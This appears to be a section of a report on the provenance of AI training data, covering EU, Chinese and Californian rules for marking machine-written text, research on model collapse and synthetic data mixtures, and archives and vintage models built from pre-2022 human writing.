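The best place to check signatures is therefore the WARC file, before extraction. The developer could verify each manifest there and copy the result into the training record as a few fields, such as the signer, the date and the stated method of production. At 200 bytes a page, these fields would add about 0.4 TiB for the 2.20 billion pages of the November 2026 crawl, compared with 6.03 TiB for the compressed plain text. Verification would also take little computation. One processor core can verify about 10,000 signatures a second, so it would need about 60 hours even if every page in the crawl had one. The main difficulty is that so few pages carry a signature.

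### Records for whole datasets

Most work on the provenance of training data concerns whole datasets. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where AI training data comes from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets, mainly ones used for fine-tuning. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% had no stated licence, and the error rate for licences was above 50%.

A later audit by the same group covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets came with a ban on commercial use. The restrictions had often disappeared when someone built a new dataset from older material. Records of authorship get lost in the same way, when the person reusing the material doesn't copy them across.

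Several groups have proposed standard forms for such records. The Data & Trust Alliance, an industry consortium, published its Data Provenance Standards in 2024. A record that follows them includes details such as who issued the dataset, when and how the data were generated, and which uses the licence allows.

These forms work well for a hospital's patient records or a bank's transactions, where one organisation produced all the data in the same way. They are much less informative for a web crawl. A form for FineWeb could correctly give "web crawling" as the method and list the crawl dates, but the same description would apply to a signed news report and an anonymous machine-written page. A model could learn from the difference only if each page had its own record and the developer put some of that record into the text, as in the experiments with source labels.

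### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI companies to mark machine-written text. Providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, must mark their systems' output in a form that software can read and make it possible to detect. Deployers, which use those systems professionally, must put a visible label on certain published text. Both duties can also apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output.

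The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. A voluntary code gives companies a recognised way to comply. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

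#### Two layers of marking, or one

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June 2026, asks providers in most cases to mark content with both signed metadata, which records that the content is AI-generated or manipulated, and an invisible watermark. The metadata is trivial to delete, but its signature is practically impossible to forge without the key. The watermark is harder to remove but provides only statistical evidence.

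IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata, although the code does not name it. IPTC also says that no technical solution yet meets all four of the Act's requirements for marking, which must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable.

The marking a text needs depends on its form. Bontcheva and colleagues distinguish "containerised" text, inside a PDF, Word or HTML file, from free-form text, a plain sequence of characters. Containerised text needs both signed metadata and a watermark, while free-form text needs only the watermark because it "cannot transport metadata". Text shorter than 200 tokens does not need a watermark. C2PA's method can in fact embed metadata in free-form text using invisible characters, but the code does not require anyone to use it.

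A web page could fall into either category, because the code's glossary gives HTML files as an example of containerised text and the text shown on a website as an example of free-form text. The category probably depends on the format in which the AI system delivers its output. Under that reading, an AI website builder that exports finished HTML would have to add signed metadata. But if a shop owner copies a blog post from a chat window into WordPress, the chatbot has delivered free-form text, and its provider's duty does not cover the HTML that WordPress creates. Much of the machine-written text on the web probably gets there in a similar way, so a crawler would find at most a watermark.

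Signed metadata can be brief even where it is mandatory. The European Commission does not require providers to keep a full history of the content. Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage them to add the name of the AI system, the company and the time of generation. The marks also leave out the human author, because the Commission says that, for privacy reasons, marking and detection should not involve processing information about the content's creator.

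#### Text that needs no mark

Several kinds of text are outside the marking duty, and some of them matter for training:

- Program code, including comments that form an integral part of it.
- Very short outputs, such as single words and image captions.
- Messages between machines that no person is meant to see.
- Standard editing, such as corrections to grammar and spelling.
- Machine translations.

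The law requires a mark on summaries and on paraphrases that change the style, structure and meaning of a text. Companies can also mark text when the law doesn't require it, as Anthropic does with translations.

The marking rules only partly cover open-weight models. A finished AI system must comply even if it is released under a free licence, but a developer that releases only a model is just encouraged to add marking. Whoever turns that model into a product must then comply.

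#### Labels on matters of public interest

Deployers must label AI-generated or manipulated text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission reads this broadly. Its examples include a newspaper website's AI summary of an article about a town council decision, a lifestyle article comparing diets for a disease, and a weather service's storm warning on social media. The duty doesn't cover fantasy novels or most product descriptions.

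Under a large exception, no label is needed if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The Commission says the review must cover the substance and include fact-checking, so a spell-check or a quick approval isn't enough. If a model makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exception no longer applies. The person or organisation responsible must also be publicly identifiable, for example in a website's terms and conditions.

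A European newspaper can therefore publish articles drafted by a model without telling its readers if an editor has checked the facts. A similar rule in the United States might not make disclosure more common than Russell and colleagues found it to be.

The exception for checked text also gives the label an unintended meaning. Bontcheva and colleagues write that the label is meant to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. But a publisher that follows the rules and labels only what it must will label only AI-written text that nobody has properly checked, so readers could use its labels to judge reliability. They couldn't use a watermark this way, because it appears in both checked and unchecked text.

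Training sets may contain few of these labels. The label has to be visible at the start of the text, for example near the headline, and the EU supplies an icon with the letters "AI". Extraction programs usually drop images and often drop the lines around a headline. A label in words is more likely to be kept, but only if it is in the main text.

#### Dates, fines and signatories

The labelling duty applied in full from 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Text published before August needs neither a mark nor a label. Text that a model wrote before then but someone published later needs a label if the duty covers it. Older crawls will therefore stay unmarked, while the newest ones may contain a growing share of marked pages.

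Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects such large fines to make the code attractive, but considers enforcement uncertain. No common tests for marking exist yet, so providers will first test their own systems, and much depends on how national authorities judge the results.

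The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open-weight models are widely used. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act but must show by other means that they comply.

The section for deployers has 192 signatories. They include a few news sites, such as Delfi and 15min in Lithuania and Dimokratia in Greece, but no major international newspaper or news agency that supplies text. Publishers have less reason to sign, because the code lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exception.

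### China and California

China's labelling measures, which also cover text, took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's rules. Chatbots and writing tools must add a visible notice at the beginning, the end or another suitable point in the text. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata containing the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, so text copied out of its file may have no hidden mark.

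China differs most from the EU in the duties it places on online platforms. Chinese platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell readers when they find one. If a file has no hidden label but the user declares it AI-generated, or the platform detects signs that it is, the platform must add a more cautious notice. In the EU, platforms that only distribute other people's content are encouraged to preserve marks but have no duty to do so under Article 50.

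California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text. A 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from 2027.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text covered | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden mark | Under the code, a watermark, plus signed metadata in suitable files | Label in the file's metadata | Images, video and audio only |
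| Visible label | Unreviewed text on matters of public interest | Text from chatbots and writing tools | Optional for the user, and not for text |
| Platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | Must look for labels and notify readers | From 2027, must not knowingly strip provenance data |

### Marks in training data

None of these rules requires developers to preserve or read marks when they collect training data. The EU code comes closest. Under its measure on the "non-removal of markings", signatories should keep existing metadata marks on content that a user puts into an AI system and that the system transforms into an output, such as a photograph that someone asks a model to edit. A web page in a training set does not fit that description, because the model learns from the page and does not return an edited version of it. The measure also does not mention watermarks.

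Signatories must forbid their users from deliberately removing or tampering with metadata marks. That does not bind a developer who finds a marked page on the open web and never agreed to the signatory's terms. China's measures ban anyone from maliciously deleting or hiding labels, but routine text extraction is probably not malicious. California's rule for platforms, which include large search engines, covers the content they distribute to users.

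Other laws require developers to describe their training data, though only in outline. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary. In the Commission's 2025 template for it, they list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. They also report synthetic data, but only data they generated for training, not machine-written pages their crawlers happened to collect. A California law, in force since January 2026, requires a general description of the datasets and a statement on whether the developer used synthetic data.

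Reading the marks may become easier, though nobody is required to do it. The EU code entitles independent researchers and research institutions to free use of the detectors with no limit on requests, although companies can first verify that applicants are experts with a legitimate need. A university that builds an open training set might qualify, but the code does not list commercial AI developers among those entitled to this access.

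By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can do this by adopting a common way to send queries to the right detector, running a shared detector, or adding to the content a public "signpost" that identifies which detector to use. The signpost would help builders of training sets most, because they could recognise marked text without access to any company's detector. But anyone trying to hide a text's origin could find the signpost just as easily, and might be able to remove it.

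## Archives of human-written text

Companies cannot add a watermark or signature to text that is already on other people's websites. Much of that text doesn't need one, because archives hold many copies dated before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and text that old is very probably human-written. These copies are valuable for training, since models trained without any original text tend to get worse.

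### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when successive models train on earlier models' output. The simplest example uses numbers instead of text. Suppose some data follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (a measure of spread). A "model" here is an estimate of those two numbers. The first model is fitted to 100 data points and generates 100 new points. The next model is fitted only to those new points, and so on.

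A sample's points lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean of the curve they came from. If each model uses the average squared distance from the sample mean as its variance, the expected variance therefore shrinks a little every round. With samples of *n* points, after *k* rounds it is

(1 − 1/*n*)^*k* × the original variance

With *n* = 100, about 37% of the variance is left on average after 100 rounds. A few runs with unusually high variance pull up that average, and a typical run ends at about 13%.

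Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant. But the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance eventually shrinks to zero even with the correction. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to *n*, so collapse is slow when the samples are large.

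When models train on text written by earlier models, rare items disappear first. Suppose a fact appears once in the original dataset, and each model writes a new dataset of the same size. The first model has a 37% chance of omitting the fact, and no later model can then recover it. In a simple model of word frequencies that Suresh and colleagues analyse, an item that appeared once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds. The chance is 82% for an item that appeared ten times, and close to 100% for one that appeared a hundred times. Facts with the fewest sources are therefore the most likely to be lost, and they are also the hardest to check against other text.

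*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) demonstrated the problem in a language model. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token passage, and the researchers fine-tuned the next model on those continuations. After several rounds, the models were worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. They also produced more of the text to which the first model gave a high probability, along with some errors that it would never have made. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original text each round, the models got only slightly worse.

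Shumailov and colleagues generated the continuations with beam search, which probably made the problem worse. Beam search looks for highly probable text instead of drawing words at random, so unusual wording was less likely to be passed on.

### Keeping the original data

In the Gaussian example, each new set of data replaces the last, whereas new web pages mostly join old ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the prediction error on the original kind of story rose from round to round. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell.

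GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first dataset in a chain, whoever wrote it, but does not test whether human writing is especially valuable.

The researchers also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Every round adds an equal amount of new data, so the data from round *i* make up 1/*i* of the collection when they arrive. Their random errors then move the fitted model only 1/*i* as far as they would alone, and add 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. After *n* rounds the error is the first model's error multiplied by

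1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If each dataset replaces the last, the error is *n* times the first model's, so it grows without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Training data for each new model | Error at round 10 | Error at round 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic data | 10 | 100 |
| Only synthetic data, with a larger amount each round | 2.93 | 5.19 |
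| The original data and all synthetic data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Generating more synthetic data slows the growth of the error, but stopping it requires keeping the original data. Developers don't need to know which items are original. If they did know, they could do better by training a model on those items alone, which would keep the error at 1.

Accumulation worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, the error continued to rise slowly even though they had kept the originals, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

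Researchers disagree about whether keeping original data solves the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse, while others count only error that grows without limit. The regression proof rules out unlimited growth but allows error to rise by up to 64%.

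Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on an unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their old data. They still regard the loss of rare content as a real threat. Two of them also worked on the accumulation study, so the papers are not fully independent.

### Synthetic data made on purpose

Research in 2025 and 2026 has moved on to the more practical question of how much synthetic text a developer should add to a training set. The developer knows the origin of this text, having chosen the model, the prompt and usually the source document, and can throw away a bad batch. None of that is possible with an unlabelled machine-written page from a crawl.

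In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They had a 7-billion-parameter model either rephrase web pages or write new "textbooks" from outlines. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. But with larger amounts of training data, a mixture of one third rephrased pages and two thirds web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

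AI-written textbooks were riskier training data than AI-rephrased web text. Models trained on textbooks alone, or on a mixture with two thirds textbooks, did clearly worse than models trained on plain web text. Models trained on a mixture with one third textbooks overtook the plain web text models after about 20 billion tokens. Rephrased text is based on something a person wrote, while a textbook written from an outline depends much more on what the model already knows. That may explain the difference, although the two kinds of text also differed in style and subject matter.

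Other studies have found different ratios. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share of synthetic text rose with model size, from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters to about 25% for one with 6 billion. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models maintained their performance over one to three rounds of training with 10–20% synthetic data. Developers already use synthetic text on a much larger scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company that prepared the Trinity models' data generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. The largest Trinity model trained on a total of 17 trillion tokens.

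The format of the synthetic text also matters. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) rewrote web pages in several formats and trained models on equal parts rewritten and original text. Models trained with pages rewritten as mathematical word problems averaged 15.3 points on 12 tests, compared with 13.8 for a standard filtered web dataset. Those trained with pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia averaged 13.1. The model that did the rewriting needed about 1 billion parameters, and larger ones brought little or no benefit.

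Some developers use no ordinary web text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens in eight languages. Its developers built it mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, generating about 100 questions per passage and answers that drew on the passage. Models trained on SYNTH scored 11 to 17 points higher than models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs. Niklaus and colleagues tested an earlier release and got the opposite result. Its average score was 10.0, below every filtered web dataset except one made of deliberately low-quality pages. The two teams used different tests and amounts of training. SYNTH's developers also say their models lag on questions that need broad knowledge of the web. This is probably because SYNTH is based on so few articles.

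The 30% synthetic text that worked for Kang and colleagues differs from the machine-written text on 24% of web pages, so their result doesn't show that today's web has about the right share. Their synthetic text was rephrased from known pages by one known model, while machine-written web pages come from many models and prompts, and some have no source document. Developers may also add synthetic text of their own. If a training set is 30% synthetic text and 70% web crawl, and the crawl is already 24% machine-written, about 47% of the whole set is machine-written, assuming that the pages are of similar length.

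Theory also suggests that the source of synthetic text matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers a network of models that train on one another's output. In this network, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model that produced the data had only stable sources. It collapses if any of its data come, even indirectly, from a model without a stable source. A developer can trace text in a deliberately made dataset such as SYNTH back to a Wikipedia article, but nobody can tell which case applies to an anonymous web page.

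### Using a date in place of an author

Developers rarely know who wrote a page, but they often know when a crawler copied it. If Common Crawl fetched a page in 2019, the text already existed then, so ChatGPT did not write it. Researchers who build AI detectors already use dates this way. To get examples of human writing for the detector in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 18 datasets, from medical papers to user reviews, and kept only text written before November 2022.

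The crawl timestamp is better evidence of a page's age than the date printed on it, because a site owner can print any date, while Common Crawl records the timestamp itself. An early timestamp proves that the text is old, but old text can also have a late timestamp if no crawler copied it sooner. A strict cutoff date therefore excludes some older human writing.

If an archive stores a content hash with each page, like the one in a signed manifest, a developer can hash another copy of the text and compare the two. A match shows that the text has not changed since the crawl, even if the copy comes from a different website. An archive could also publish its full list of hashes with a trusted time-stamp, so that nobody could later add a backdated page. Because any small change breaks the match, the developer should hash only the extracted text, without menus or advertisements.

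Visokay and colleagues estimate that the machine-written share was low before late 2022, which supports the usual cutoff. But some older text also came from machines:

- People used automatic translation long before ChatGPT, and some websites published the results without checking them.
- Simple programs filled in templates for weather reports, company results and encyclopedia entries. One program wrote most of the articles in the Cebuano Wikipedia, in a language of the Philippines.
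- OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 from 2020, so a small amount of text from language models was online before the cutoff.

An earlier cutoff, such as the end of 2019, would remove most of the text generated by GPT-3, but it would not help with translations and templates.

An old web page may have been rewritten since it was published. Suppose a travel site published a guide to Lisbon in 2018 and had a chatbot rewrite it in 2024. The web address and printed date may be unchanged, but a developer who downloads the page today gets the machine-written version. A 2018 crawl still has the original, so the developer needs the archived text and not just a list of old addresses.

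The cutoff also discards much human writing. Of the dated English pages Pew Research Center examined from after ChatGPT's release, an AI detector flagged 35% as machine-written. If that figure is about right, a cutoff discards nearly two human-written pages for each machine-written one. Filtering with a detector would keep more of the new human writing, but it would also remove some human-written pages and miss some machine-written ones.

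### What the main collections contain

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains government documents, books, newspapers, scientific papers, code and some web text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains English text from 30 sources, including patents dating back to 1782 and British parliamentary debates since 1918. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) contains Harvard Library books that Google scanned. The table compares these collections with DCLM-Pool, the older web crawl that Mohri and colleagues used in their filtering experiments.

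| Collection | Size | Period | Licence | Record of origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion tokens | 18th century or earlier to 2024 | Public domain or open | Source address and licence for most documents, with creation years |
| Common Pile | 7.6 TB, about 1 trillion tokens | Collected in late 2024 | Public domain or open | A named source, with licences checked source by source |
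| Institutional Books | 983,004 volumes, 242 billion tokens | Mostly 1820–1920 | Public-domain books, with non-commercial terms at launch | A library catalogue record for each volume |
| DCLM-Pool | 240 trillion tokens | Common Crawl before 2023 | Mostly none | Web address and crawl time in Common Crawl's files |

DCLM-Pool is by far the largest archive, and nearly all of it predates ChatGPT, but it has the weakest record of who wrote the text. FineWeb is less suitable as a whole because it includes crawls up to June 2025, but a developer could use its crawl dates to select the older part.

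Common Corpus and the Common Pile have no cutoff at November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. For legal reasons, Kandpal and colleagues left datasets generated by language models out of the Common Pile, but they included web pages, forum posts and code from the following two years. Some of that may be unlabelled machine-written text, since an open licence does not show who or what wrote a text.

Records can also be wrong. Kandpal and colleagues describe "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. To avoid it, they used only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for open licences and then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand. They criticise Common Corpus for including papers from OpenAlex, a catalogue known for inaccurate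 licence information, and for not keeping a licence for every document. Records of authorship have a similar problem, because a reposted article can carry the wrong name as easily as the wrong licence.

Library catalogues are compiled more carefully but still have gaps. Cargnelutti and colleagues found a usable date for only 68% of the catalogue records. Of the dated volumes, 89% were from 1820 to 1920. Most of the undated ones are therefore probably old too, but a strict date filter would remove them. Their dataset marks every field that software generated, such as a book's predicted topic, to distinguish it from the librarians' records.

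Text from these collections can train useful models. Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile, and they performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size. Those Llama models date from 2023, so this is a modest standard today.

#### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is different from these collections because people are still adding to it and checking it. In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators delete a page without the usual week of discussion if there are clear signs that a language model wrote it and nobody properly reviewed it. These signs include a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist. Under a later guideline, editors should not use language models to generate new articles, but they may use them for light copy-editing and for translations that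 an editor has checked.

These rules work best against careless use. An editor who removes the chatbot's remarks and fixes the references leaves few signs of AI use, so new Wikipedia text may not be human-written. Other people can challenge the text, but this is closer to evidence that it is reliable than evidence that a human wrote it.

Wikipedia also stores every version of each article with its date and the account that saved it, so a developer can reconstruct the encyclopedia as it was on any day. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish text, describes TiMaGPT, a series of 12 small models trained partly on such reconstructions, each with a different cutoff year from 2011 to 2022. A developer could use the same method to combine Wikipedia as it was in November 2022 with later edits from long-standing editors, and label the two parts differently.

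### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models only on text from before a certain date. These "vintage" models test date cutoffs in practice and show how much modern models depend on modern text.

| Model | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913 |
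| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 |

In *Introducing talkie* (2026), the model's developers, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, measured how improbable it rated short descriptions of historical events. The improbability increased for events after the model's cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports the same kind of increase for TypewriterLM and other historical models. Llama 3.1, which was trained on modern text, rated events from all periods about equally improbable.

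These results suggest that the cutoffs mostly worked. If the training data had contained a lot of modern text with old dates, perhaps from new introductions to old books, the models would have assigned higher probabilities to later events. However, a few misdated texts would hardly change an average. Developers could run the same test on a model with a November 2022 cutoff, using events from 2023 onwards.

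Talkie's developers also trained a modern twin with the same design and amount of computation. According to Particle.news' *Talkie, a 13B ‘Vintage’ AI Trained on Pre-1931 Texts*, talkie does worse than its twin overall but about as well on basic language understanding and simple work with numbers. A major cause of the gap is the poor quality of the scanned text, in which software has misread many letters.

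The comparison does not show whether machine-written text helps or harms a model, because the two models' training texts differ in subject, vocabulary and scanning errors as well as in date. A fairer test would compare models trained on a crawl from just before November 2022 and on a recent crawl of the same size and quality.

Even these models are not completely free of modern influence. To make talkie answer questions, its developers fine-tuned it on material from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then used a language model to judge its answers in further training. This could have taught talkie some of the judge's preferences, even though those preferences were absent from its pretraining text.

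### What old text costs

A model trained only on text from before November 2022 lacks information about later elections, medicines and software. A search tool can supply recent facts when the model answers a question, but the model's assessment of today's web pages then depends on reliability signals learned from older ones. A developer could instead train the model on old text first and add recent text later, labeled with its date.

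Archives also preserve some people's writing much more than others'. Harvard's scanned books are those its librarians acquired, and Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that the books contain racism, sexism and colonial attitudes. Common Corpus has at least 10 billion tokens in each of nine languages, but far fewer in most others. Historical collections outside English are smaller still. *Wieszcz-XIX* contains 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, while talkie has 260 billion tokens of English.

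The amount of text is another limit. Langlais and colleagues report that recent models with public documentation were trained on 14 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. Common Corpus, the Common Pile and Institutional Books together have about 3.2 trillion tokens, and fewer once a developer removes the overlaps. DCLM-Pool has 240 trillion tokens, but the standard filters reduce it to about 3.8 trillion. Models can train on the same text more than once, with diminishing returns after about four passes. Four passes over the filtered crawl would come to about 15 trillion tokens, near the bottom of the range for recent models. Looser filters or deliberate rephrasing could increase the supply.

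#### Who has access

Website owners are making their text harder to collect. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restrict crawling for 45% of the C4 training set. Another 5%, drawn disproportionately from the best-maintained sources, was fully blocked. Kandpal and colleagues mention that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply from mid-2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared.

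American news publishers have asked Common Crawl to delete their pages from its archive. This goes further than blocking its crawler, which leaves existing copies in place. Publishers have good reasons to object to the unpaid use of their work, but deletion would remove dated, human-written originals from the public archive. Companies that had already downloaded them could keep their copies, while new companies and university researchers would have to rely more on recent text, a larger share of which is machine-written.

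The Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that represents authors who want their work to be widely read, spent more than a year studying how research libraries could provide books for AI training. According to its summary of the final report, *The Public Interest Corpus* (2026), access to books has so far depended mostly on which companies can afford to license, scrape or otherwise acquire the text. Academic researchers and small public-interest organisations have largely missed out.

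Public collections reduce this advantage. Anyone can build on DCLM-Pool, at least for now. Harvard published its books so that people outside the largest companies could use them, but at launch the non-commercial terms ruled out training a commercial model on them.

### Adding new human writing

The easiest way to get more human writing is to digitise more of what already exists. Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative, which released the university library's books, is working with Boston Public Library, which is scanning millions of pages of public-domain newspapers. Newspapers are hard to digitise because software has to work out which columns belong together. They would add accounts of local events and ordinary people that seldom appear in books, and each issue is dated. Better scanning software could also improve the text of books already in the archives.

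Recorded speech is another source. Kandpal and colleagues hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels and used software to transcribe over 470,000 hours of openly licensed video. At 150 words a minute, that is about 4 billion words. A recording shows who spoke and often when, but not who wrote the script. Official records have the same weakness, since researchers have found signs of undisclosed machine-written text in British and Swedish parliamentary documents.

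Publishers could sign new articles and state how they were written, but the signature would only show that the publisher made the statement. A publisher that kept drafts, interview notes and edit histories would have better evidence. An archive could inspect a random sample of these records and stop accepting text from publishers whose records did not support their claims. This would take far less work than checking every article, and it would give publishers a reason to be honest.

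An archive could also pay people to write under supervision, without access to a language model. This would give the strongest evidence that the text is human-written, but it is far too slow for pretraining. If each person writes 1,000 words a day for 220 days a year, a billion tokens (about 750 million words) would take around 3,400 person-years.

A much smaller collection could still be useful for testing AI-text detectors. Researchers currently measure how often detectors wrongly flag human writing by running them on pages from before 2022, but people's writing has changed since then, partly because they now read so much machine-written text. A few thousand texts written under supervision each year, in many languages and by people of different ages and abilities, would show whether the detectors still recognise human writing. Fifty people working at the same pace could write 10,000 texts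 of 1,000 words in about eleven months.
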